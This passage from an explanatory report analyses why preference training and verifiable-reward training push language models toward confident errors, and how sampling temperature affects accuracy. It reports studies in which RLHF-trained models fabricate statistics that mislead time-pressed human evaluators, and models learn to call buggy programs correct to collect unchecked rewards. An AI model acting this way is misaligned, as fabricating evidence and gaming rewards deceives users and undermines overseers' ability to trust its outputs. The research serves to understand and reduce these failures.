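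The rise in confident errors is better supported. With the usual chat format, every pair in the main comparison and the template test shows at least a tenfold increase. The exact size of the increase is much less certain, and some individual question sets show smaller increases, such as a sevenfold one for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. It is also unclear how well the result applies to the largest commercial models. Qwen3-14B did no better than Qwen3-8B in this respect, but two sizes from one family are weak evidence about models many times larger.

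### Wrong answers that are harder to detect

RLHF could also make errors more convincing without making them more frequent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people who had limited time to check a model's work.

In the first task, a model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. For each task, Wen and colleagues used 250 problems and compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after RLHF.

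The reading experiment used two reward models. One was trained on general user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. RLHF with this reward model raised approval of the language model's answers by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved their accuracy. On questions the language model got wrong both before and after RLHF, evaluators accepted its answers 47% of the time before and 70% after. The other reward model was trained on judgements of similar reading tasks, and with it the acceptance rates were 41% before and 65% after.

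For programming, Wen and colleagues based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had also relied on a few simple tests. The students accepted 30% of wrong programs before RLHF and 48% after. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but evaluators found the later version's evidence more persuasive. In one case, the later version supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The earlier version's arguments were easier to reject because they sometimes contradicted themselves. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved, and the model's remaining errors misled people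 far less often.

Other researchers later inspected the code and argued that the experiment was unrealistic. In the reading task, the reward models scored arguments without seeing the passage, so they could not check quotations or factual claims. The model being trained saw only the start of each passage, and the critics estimated that nearly nine in ten of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model in this position can increase its reward by sounding plausible but has little opportunity to do so by being right. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the task descriptions cut short.

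The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained. They also switched to a newer model and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of stagnating. When they cut the passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore made a large difference, but the newer model or the new prompts also changed the result. The critics did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, the programming task or the other reward model.

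Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model deliberately, to imitate real evaluators, who often can't read a long source in the time available. They added that many developers without the resources of the largest laboratories also shorten their inputs. They also said they had never instructed the model to deceive or directly rewarded it for doing so.

The experiment remains good evidence that training against a judge who can't check the facts, an especially pure case of naive RLHF, can produce more persuasive falsehoods. It is weak evidence about the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF, where the judge and the model usually have more information.

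### Current models differ widely

In 2026, even finished commercial models varied greatly in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions it did not answer correctly. In October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at their maximum effort settings, and Gemini 4 Carbon at its high setting, so the conditions were not identical.

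The low rates show that a modern chatbot does not have to guess whenever it lacks an answer, but not how much of the difference is due to RLHF. The models come from different companies and differ in training data, size and probably rewards, and there are no matching scores for their base versions. A company could have lowered the rate by rewarding abstention, by adding examples of abstention during SFT, or in some other way.

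The rates also leave out correct answers, so they don't show how many each model gave. To measure the effect of preference training, a tester would need the same model's accuracy and hallucination rate immediately before and after it.

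## Why does training on human preferences favour confident guesses?

If human raters can't check the facts, RLHF can reward a confident falsehood as much as the truth, and it will usually reward both more than "I don't know". This teaches the model to guess. Problems with the reward model, the fine-tuning data and the training objective can make this worse, and researchers have tried to fix each one.

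### From comparisons to rewards

The reward model learns from raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward r. The Bradley-Terry formula links these numbers to the raters' choices:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is 1 point higher and to 88% if it is 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices raters made. Whether an answer is true affects training only through those choices. If raters pick a fluent falsehood over an honest "I don't know", the reward model learns to score the falsehood higher.

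Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards. A model that pursued reward alone could drift into odd text that happens to score well, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × average of ln(new probability / starting probability)

where both averages cover the answers that the new model gives. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

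At the optimum, the reward minus β × ln(new probability / starting probability) is the same for every possible answer. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from an answer with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the total. Rearranging this gives

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

so each answer's starting probability grows or shrinks according to its reward, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

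### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 30% of the time and incorrectly 30% of the time, and says "I don't know" the other 40%. Raters can't check the facts, so they give every confident answer a reward of 1 and every "I don't know" a reward of 0.

With β at 0.5, the multiplier for a confident answer is e^(1/0.5), or about 7.39, and the multiplier for an abstention is 1. Right and wrong answers each get a weight of 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.22, and abstentions keep their weight of 0.40. Dividing by the total of 4.83 gives about 46% right, 46% wrong and 8% abstention. The table shows how the result depends on β.

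| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| β = 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| β = 0.5 | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| β = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | under 0.01% |

When β = 0.5, the model answers about 32 of every 100 questions that it previously declined, getting 16 right and 16 wrong. It hasn't learned any new facts, and half of its attempted answers are still wrong. But it now makes 46 false statements instead of 30, and it looks much more helpful to a rater who can't check its answers.

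Real training only approximates this optimum, and real rewards are messier, but the formula shows that the result of RLHF depends on the starting model's habits. If SFT has already made abstention very rare, it can stay rare even under a reward that favours it, because the reward is multiplying a very small probability.

### Raters and reward models that favour confidence

Raters can even prefer wrong answers to right ones, since a false answer may contain invented details that make it more appealing than a plain true one. If wrong answers in the example earned 1.5 points and right ones still earned 1, the optimum at β = 0.5 would be about 70% wrong and 26% right, with abstention below 5%.

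Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments had only minutes to check each answer, and they accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. Huang and colleagues also attribute confident errors partly to people's preference for assertive answers. They cite research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test raters in their own experiments.

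Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models more directly in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs a better answer with a worse one, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. The number was chosen at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low, so it carried no information about the answer's quality.

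Leng and colleagues tested a conventional reward model and a model trained with DPO, whose probabilities can also serve as rewards. Both gave clearly higher rewards to an answer with a high confidence number than to the same answer with a low one, whether it was the better or the worse answer of its pair. When the better answers had low numbers and the worse answers had high ones, both models ranked the worse answer first much more often.

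This bias could explain why models tend to report higher confidence after preference training. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Models with only SFT gave a fairly wide range of ratings, while those also trained with RLHF or DPO mostly gave high ones.

Leng and colleagues tried two fixes. The first trains the reward model further on answers with confidence scores attached, so that it rewards a preferred answer more when the stated confidence is high and a rejected answer more when the stated confidence is low.

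The second repair changes how training uses the reward model's scores, without changing the reward model itself. The software removes the confidence line, scores the answer, and compares that score with a running average of recent ones. Suppose an answer scores 2 and the average is 1. A stated confidence of 90% would raise the reward to 2.4, and one of 20% would lower it to 1.7. If the average were 3, the answer would count as poor, and 90% confidence would lower the reward to 1.6.

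Both repairs reduced calibration error on six sets of questions compared with ordinary RLHF, with similar or better accuracy. On grade-school mathematics problems, the first repair cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Asking for confidence scores during training without changing the reward model did not work as well.

However, neither repair checks whether an answer is true. The first treats preferred answers as deserving high confidence, and the second does the same for answers with above-average rewards. If raters systematically prefer a certain kind of falsehood, both repairs will teach the model to be confident in it. The experiment also measured the effect of numerical ratings, so it's unclear whether reward models favour "definitely" over "I think" to the same degree.

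### Reward models have gaps in their knowledge

A reward model is usually a modified language model, so some topics will be unfamiliar to it too. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. For one model, all the training answers on unfamiliar topics were correct, and for another they were all incorrect. On new unfamiliar questions, the first model tended to give high rewards to both right and wrong answers, while the second tended to give low rewards to both.

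An ordinary training set can produce the first pattern by accident. Kang and colleagues trained a "standard" reward model, based on Llama 2 7B, to score biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5. Some of the highly rated texts may have contained true details that the smaller model could not recognise. It could then have learned to score unfamiliar details highly. In tests, it greatly overestimated the quality of texts on unfamiliar topics.

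To fix this, Kang and colleagues trained a "conservative" reward model on texts that Llama 2 7B itself had produced. When Llama writes about topics it doesn't know, most of its claims are false, so the reward model's training data contains mostly low scores for unfamiliar material. They then used each reward model to train a language model. The table shows the average share of claims in each language model's output that were true.

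| | SFT only | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The conservative version produced about as many true facts as the standard version and many fewer false ones, so it did not improve just by writing less. For example, when asked about the television series *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The conservative version made a much smaller mistake, calling it a series of short films featuring puppets.

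Both reward models learned from an automated fact-checker's scores, which added 2 points for each true fact and subtracted 3 for each false one, so this was not naive RLHF. The standard reward model still overrated answers about unfamiliar topics. Basing the training scores on fact-checks therefore isn't enough if the reward model can't check new answers the same way.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

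SFT can teach a model to guess before RLHF begins. Kang and colleagues argue that when a model can't work out the answers to some of its training questions, it learns what kind of answer those questions usually get and gives the same kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer to every unfamiliar one was B or C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model came to choosing between B and C at random.

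They found a similar effect with trivia questions, using three versions of the training data. When every question came with its correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar questions had "I don't know" as their answer, it increasingly abstained instead. A third version had just as many "I don't know" answers but assigned them to questions at random, and that model abstained at the same rate however familiar the question was. Training therefore has to pair "I don't know" with the questions the model can't answer.

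Training on unfamiliar facts can also damage knowledge a model already has. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained models on 8,000 facts they already knew and 8,000 they did not, then tested them on other facts they had known before training. In the smallest model, accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unfamiliar facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at about 96%.

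Kaplan and colleagues found evidence that something other than a general habit of guessing caused this drop. They taught models which countries made-up places were in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models had no prior knowledge of either kind, so a habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases. But after a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 points with the codes.

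Partly realistic names fell in between. The new facts seem to interfere with old ones that the model represents similarly, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model more likely to place Milan there too.

These results are compatible with the findings of Kang and colleagues, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only mistakes on questions that the model had previously answered correctly. They did not test what happens when the model never knew the answer. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can apparently both teach a model to guess and make it forget things it knew.

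The forgetting is fairly easy to reduce. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model's predictions, much like the β penalty in RLHF. This cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Updating only the model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens, also preserved old knowledge, but the model then learned almost none of the new facts.

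With ordinary instruction data, where most of the factual content is incidental, standard SFT lowered the score by 7.4 points from its peak. The drop was 1.7 points with the penalty and 0.9 with the attention-only method. The effect also appears in realistic training, but it is smaller.

### Does DPO push confidence up without limit?

DPO has no separate reward model, but it uses the same formulas. If the new probability is proportional to the starting probability times e^(reward/β), then each answer has an implied reward of β × ln(new probability / starting probability), plus a constant that cancels out when two answers are compared. The margin m is the preferred answer's implied reward minus the rejected answer's. DPO puts this margin into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises

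loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−m))

The loss is 0.69 when the margin is 0, 0.13 when it is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4. It keeps falling as the margin widens but never reaches zero.

Huang and colleagues argue that DPO makes models overconfident. Suppose a comparison involves a fact the starting model hasn't learned, so it assigns both answers about the same low probability. DPO can always reduce the loss further by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In their analysis, this eventually drives the probability of the preferred answer's first token towards 100%, whether or not the answer is true.

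The loss does behave this way for a single comparison, but the conclusion about confidence doesn't strictly follow. The margin depends on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it can grow if the rejected answer becomes extremely unlikely while the preferred one stays at 30%. Disagreement among raters also limits the margin. If 75% of them prefer one answer, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 3, or about 1.1.

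The argument also doesn't explain why the model favours guesses over abstentions. If raters preferred "I don't know", the same loss would make the model more likely to abstain. Moreover, the argument describes what training tends towards, and the pressure weakens as the margin grows. At a margin of 4, the pressure is less than 4% of what it was at the start, so how much confidence rises in practice has to be measured.

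Huang and colleagues tested a fix that caps the margin. Once a comparison's margin reaches the cap, widening it further no longer reduces the loss. The cap is lower when the starting model is less certain how to begin its answer. They trained an already tuned version of Mistral-7B on 3,000 comparisons for up to ten passes and counted confident errors on the same 22,267 questions as before.

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO | Accuracy, standard DPO | Accuracy, capped DPO |
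|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,615 | 1,615 | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

After eight passes, the capped version made 35.3% fewer confident errors than standard DPO and was more accurate. Two of the paper's tables give different results for two, three and five passes, but they match on the rows shown here.

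After a single pass, the cap made much less difference, reducing confident errors by 2% to 11% across four starting models, because standard DPO had barely increased them. The cap also left most existing confident errors in place. The best result still had 1,480, while the base version of Mistral-7B made fewer than 100.

The strength of the penalty, β, mattered about as much as the cap. After one pass of standard DPO, the model made 1,701 confident errors with β at 0.05, 1,630 at 0.10 and 1,595 at 0.20. This fits the general formula, in which a lower β lets the model move further from its starting point.

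The source of the comparisons mattered too. The main experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements. With Anthropic's dataset of human preferences instead, the number after one pass was 1,718, or 1,627 with the cap.

The pattern didn't hold for Qwen3-8B, which showed no runaway growth in how strongly it favoured its first choice of token and got no benefit from the cap. But the full DPO stage of Tülu 3, described earlier, more than doubled that model's confident errors. One pass may therefore have had little effect in these experiments because the dataset was small and some of the starting models were already overconfident. DPO can clearly increase confident errors, but the shape of its loss doesn't make a large increase inevitable.

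Training on more factual answers doesn't remove the problem either. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), SFT and DPO on answers with high factuality scores reduced hallucination only modestly, while reinforcement learning with a direct check against evidence reduced it more.

### When an abstention scores the same as an error

Checking answers accurately solves the problem of raters who can't recognise the truth, but it can still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing can't lower the score on such an exam, and even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

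Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge. Model A admits when it is unsure and never hallucinates, while Model B always guesses. Model B scores higher on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, as most popular ones do, so developers who choose or tune models by these scores will tend to favour it. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks score abstentions, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

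Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can build this incentive directly into training. The earlier model starts with 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers and 40% abstentions. If it can't tell which of its guesses are right, and a right answer now earns 1 point while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, guessing earns 0.5 points on average. With β at 0.5, abstentions fall to 20%, and right and wrong answers rise to 40% each.

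That is less guessing than when raters couldn't check facts, but still more than at the start. If only a tenth of the model's guesses were right, abstention would fall slightly, to 35%. Right-or-wrong grading therefore encourages guessing most where guesses are often right. The example leaves out what the model might learn from the check, which could make more of its answers correct.

Kang and colleagues tested a related reward on trivia questions, giving 2 points for a right answer and taking away 3 for a wrong answer or an abstention. As the questions became less familiar, the model guessed at random more often, but when there was no penalty for abstaining, it abstained more often instead.

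Automatic checks can also miss some kinds of error. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether computer programs had bugs. A test can confirm that a program has a bug but can't generally prove that it has none, so they rewarded every verdict of "correct" without checking it. When this guaranteed reward was larger than the expected reward for finding a bug, training usually taught the models to call buggy programs correct.

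### Has RLVR made models less willing to abstain?

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that it can. They trained four models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but that reply earned no reward. They then tested the models on questions that had no answer.

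In one such question, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the model must find the erased number from the average of the rest. The original problem gave the first integer, but the altered version left it out. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other three models abstained on 1% or less of these problems after training. None of the models abstained very often before training, so the training worsened an existing weakness.

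Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding "I don't know" on those raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate to 85%. But its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still abstained on only 4% of the unanswerable word problems.

The repaired Qwen model also abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. But Shi and colleagues didn't test it on any answerable factual questions. A model that had learned to abstain on everything except mathematics would have done just as well, so this result doesn't show that the Qwen model could recognise the limits of its factual knowledge.

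*KARL* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff, with right-or-wrong rewards improving accuracy but eliminating abstention. A broader comparison makes it less clear that reinforcement learning is the cause. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted how many factual questions different models left unanswered, and measured accuracy and calibration error on the questions that every model in a group had attempted.

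| Model | Unanswered questions | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B model with SFT on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B model with reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Among the 14B models, SFT on reasoning examples alone eliminated about 90% of abstentions, and the model with reinforcement learning did not abstain any less. The 32B models showed a similar pattern. However, the SFT models had learned from text generated by DeepSeek-R1, which had undergone reinforcement learning, so they may have copied its tendency to answer.

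DeepSeek-R1 also abstained much less than DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate and better calibrated on the questions that both attempted. Tu and colleagues describe its accuracy as modest on the questions that only it attempted. A model can therefore abstain less and still give better answers.

Other studies disagree about the overall effect. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one study in which SFT followed by RLVR could reduce hallucination, while either method alone tended to increase it, and another in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after SFT. The second study, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), began by comparing finished models such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which differ in more than the reward.

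## Does lowering the temperature make answers more accurate?

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but it mainly improves accuracy on questions where the model already ranks the right answer first. On those questions, it removes errors that come from randomly picking a lower-ranked answer. When a false answer ranks first, a lower temperature makes that answer more likely.

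Unlike RLHF, lowering the temperature needs no training. A developer sets the temperature by sending a number, usually between 0 and 2, with each request. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, describe the common advice to use low values for factual questions and higher ones for creative writing. They note that guides to the setting rarely cite any evidence. OpenAI raised its default from 0.7 for GPT-3.5 to 1.0 for GPT-4 without explaining why.

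### How temperature changes the probabilities

A model's token probabilities come from scores, and the software divides each score by the temperature, T, before converting the scores into probabilities. This is the same as raising each original probability p to the power 1/T, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%:

new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5, the power is 2, so a token that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. At T = 2, the power is one half, and the same token becomes only about 1.7 times as likely. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software uses greedy decoding instead, which takes the most probable token.

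Temperature never changes which token ranks first, because raising two probabilities to the same positive power leaves the larger one larger. Lowering it makes the model pick the top-ranked token more often, but can't move a correct token from second place to first.

### Two questions at three temperatures

Suppose a model answers each question with a single choice among a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". The table shows what happens on two questions as the temperature falls. The wrong answer is initially the most likely on one question, and the right answer is initially the most likely on the other.

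| Question | Reply | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer ranks first | Wrong | 45% | 55% | 100% |
| | Right | 35% | 34% | 0% |
| | "I don't know" | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| Right answer ranks first | Right | 60% | 78% | 100% |
| | Wrong | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| | "I don't know" | 10% | 2% | 0% |

Whether errors fall overall depends on the mix of questions. If the model ranks the wrong answer first on a share q of them, the error rate is 0.45q + 0.30(1 − q) at T = 1 and q at T = 0. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 therefore reduces errors only if q is below 0.30/0.85, or about 35%.

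Accuracy and errors can also rise together. If the wrong answer ranks first on 40% of the questions, the totals are:

| Reply | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong | 36% | 34% | 40% |
| "I don't know" | 14% | 6% | 0% |

At T = 0 the model gives more right answers than at T = 1, but also more wrong ones, because it no longer abstains. A test that counted only right answers would show an improvement. With this mix, T = 0.5 is better than T = 0 because it gives as many right answers and fewer wrong ones.

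When "I don't know" is the model's most likely answer, lowering the temperature makes it abstain more often, and at T = 0 it always abstains. But training with a reward that favours guessing over abstaining tends to make guesses more likely than "I don't know". Lowering the temperature after that training can remove the few abstentions that remain.

### Calibrated models have more to gain

A low temperature should improve accuracy, on average, in a calibrated model that always has to answer. Suppose such a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) always picks the first and is right 60% of the time. Sampling at T = 1 picks each answer with the probability the model gives it. Because the model is calibrated, each answer is also correct with that probability, so the accuracy is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%. This sum of squares never exceeds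 the largest probability, so greedy decoding never does worse on average.

An overconfident model gains less from a lower temperature. If it gives its first choice a probability of 98% whether or not that choice is right, random sampling picks something else only 2% of the time, so lowering the temperature can change at most 2% of its answers. Preference training often pushes probabilities towards this pattern, so lowering the temperature has little effect on the confident errors that such training adds.

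### An early token can decide the answer

Real answers usually contain several tokens, which the model chooses one at a time. Suppose a model is naming the author of a book. It gives the correct answer, "Mary Jones", a probability of 40%, and two wrong answers, "John Smith" and "John Brown", 31% and 29%. The right answer is the most probable complete answer, but "John" is the more probable first token, at 60%. Greedy decoding picks "John" and then "Smith". Unless the model later corrects itself, it will be wrong every time at T = 0, while sampling at T = 1 would be right 40% of the time.

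Changing the temperature therefore preserves the ranking of tokens at each step but can change the ranking of complete answers. Huang and colleagues argue that, for names, most of the uncertainty is in the first token and the later ones are nearly certain. So a model that starts writing the wrong name will usually finish it.

They also checked where the right answer's first token ranked when tuned models made confident errors, using 500 errors from Mistral-7B and 500 from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. For TriviaQA questions, which tend to cover better-known subjects, the median rank was 6 in Mistral and 5 in Qwen. For PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, it was 42 in Mistral and 16 in Qwen. In only 2% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and question set, the right token ranked first and the model went wrong later in the answer.

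Among errors where the right token ranked second to fifth, its score was still typically 4.5 to 5.3 points below the top token's. At T = 1, that gap makes the right token about 90 to 200 times less likely than the top one. Lowering T to 0.5 squares that ratio, making the right token roughly 8,000 to 40,000 times less likely.

### Repeatable answers, and why they can still vary

When a model gives the same answer twice at a low temperature, it has mostly just repeated the same calculation, though a user may take the agreement as confirmation. Answers that differ can warn the user of an error, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. A low temperature can hide that warning without making the answer true. Methods that detect hallucinations by comparing several samples also depend on this variation.

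Even T = 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's scores depend on huge numbers of additions, and a server may do them in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing together. The differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. A provider may also update its software or the model between requests.

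*Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* (Jarrett, Hill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this variation. The researchers asked GPT-4o for exactly three possible diagnoses for each of four emergency patients, repeating each request 250 times at each temperature. At T = 0, the 250 lists for one patient contained only three different diagnoses, the minimum possible. The lists for the other three patients contained four, five and six, even after the researchers had merged different names for the same condition. At T = 1, each patient's lists together contained between 24 and 29 different diagnoses.

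### Exams show little change in average accuracy

Renze and Guven tested nine models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2. Their multiple-choice exam had 100 questions from ten sets, covering subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature from 0.0 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1. Most models became slightly less accurate as the temperature rose, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

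They also gave GPT-3.5 a longer exam of 1,000 questions. The result was again not significant (p = 0.403), meaning that differences at least as large would appear about 40% of the time if temperature had no effect. On the shorter exam, they raised GPT-3.5's temperature further. Its text soon became incoherent above 1.0, and its accuracy fell to zero at about 1.6.

Average accuracy stayed about the same across temperatures, but accuracy on individual problems changed considerably. On two of the ten question sets, one of law-school logic puzzles and one of school mathematics, accuracy differed significantly between temperatures. Renze and Guven attributed this to all-or-nothing behaviour at T = 0 and more random answers at higher settings. This fits the worked example, where T = 0 makes some uncertain answers consistently right and others consistently wrong.

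The exams gave no credit for abstaining, so they don't show how temperature affects how often a model says "I don't know". The main prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which gives a model a chance to correct a mistake before choosing an answer. Renze and Guven recommend T = 0 for problem-solving because it makes results easier to reproduce without lowering accuracy. That is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't show that T = 0 reduces hallucination.

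Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, tested 12 open models over a wider range of temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.9. They measured six abilities and found that larger models' scores varied less with temperature. The table shows the largest variation, as a percentage, for any model of each size.

| Ability | Small models (1 to 4 billion parameters) | Large models (40 to 80 billion) |
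|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 154% | 4% |
| Causal reasoning | 146% | 19% |
| Following instructions | 155% | 22% |
| Translation | 192% | 77% |

Summarisation and following instructions tended to get worse as the temperature rose, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.40. The correlation for causal reasoning was only −0.07, and medium and large models did slightly better on it at 1.3. These results are weak evidence about lowering the temperature from 1 to 0, because the range includes settings far above those people normally use for factual questions. The tests also didn't count false statements. For example, the summarisation score measured how much of the wording matched an expert's summary, and a summary can share most of that wording while getting a fact wrong.

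### A clear benefit, when the model has the facts

Jarrett and colleagues found a larger effect in their emergency cases. They took four patient cases from a training course for doctors and ran each one with and without the physical examination findings at five temperatures, producing 10,000 responses in total. The table shows how often GPT-4o's leading diagnosis was correct at the lowest and highest temperatures.

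| Condition | With examination, T = 0 | With examination, T = 1 | Without examination, T = 0 | Without examination, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cryptococcal meningitis (a fungal infection) | 100% | 88.8% | 100% | 82.8% |
| Ascending cholangitis (a bile duct infection) | 100% | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Myxoedema coma (severe thyroid failure) | 100% | 98.4% | 0% | 9.2% |
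| Average | 100% | 89.4% | 50% | 48% |

When the model had the examination findings, it ranked the right diagnosis first for every patient, so a low temperature eliminated the errors. Without them, its leading diagnosis for two patients was wrong in all 250 attempts at T = 0. Raising the temperature occasionally produced the right diagnosis for one of these patients but made the model less reliable on the patient with meningitis, so average accuracy hardly changed.

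The missing findings affected accuracy much more than the temperature did. Removing them halved accuracy at T = 0. For myxoedema coma, the list of three diagnoses still included the right one every time at T = 0 and 83% of the time at T = 1, so a doctor who read the whole list would still have benefited from the lower setting.

The prompt required three diagnoses and prohibited words such as "possible" and "probable", so the model could not abstain or hedge. GPT-4o's perfect score at T = 0 is also weaker evidence than 1,000 responses would suggest, because repeating each of the four cases 250 times mostly repeats the same four results. A separate clinical trial, covered in the next section, found no significant improvement at temperature 0.

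### Effects on false statements

Temperature may matter more in longer text because the model has more opportunities to make a mistake. If it has a 1% chance of making a harmful random choice at each token, and the choices are independent, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 tokens.

In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, a study of drug discovery, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B describe molecules from their chemical notation at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. They used software to measure how well each description agreed with one by MolT5, a model trained to describe molecules. The lower the temperature, the more closely the descriptions agreed with MolT5's.

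However, the reference descriptions also came from a model and may have contained errors. Even at the study's usual, moderate temperature of 0.6, the general-purpose models scored only about 7% to 14% for factual consistency, so their descriptions rarely matched the reference. Yuan and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the descriptions helped models predict properties such as toxicity. Changing the temperature changed the accuracy of those predictions by no more than 3%, which shows that factual consistency can change without much effect on the score for a later task.

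*Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination* (Kabakuş, 2026) compared temperature with prompting on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods. It tested three small open models: Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Phi-3 Mini. Prompt instructions made a significant difference to all three, while temperature had a comparatively minor effect.

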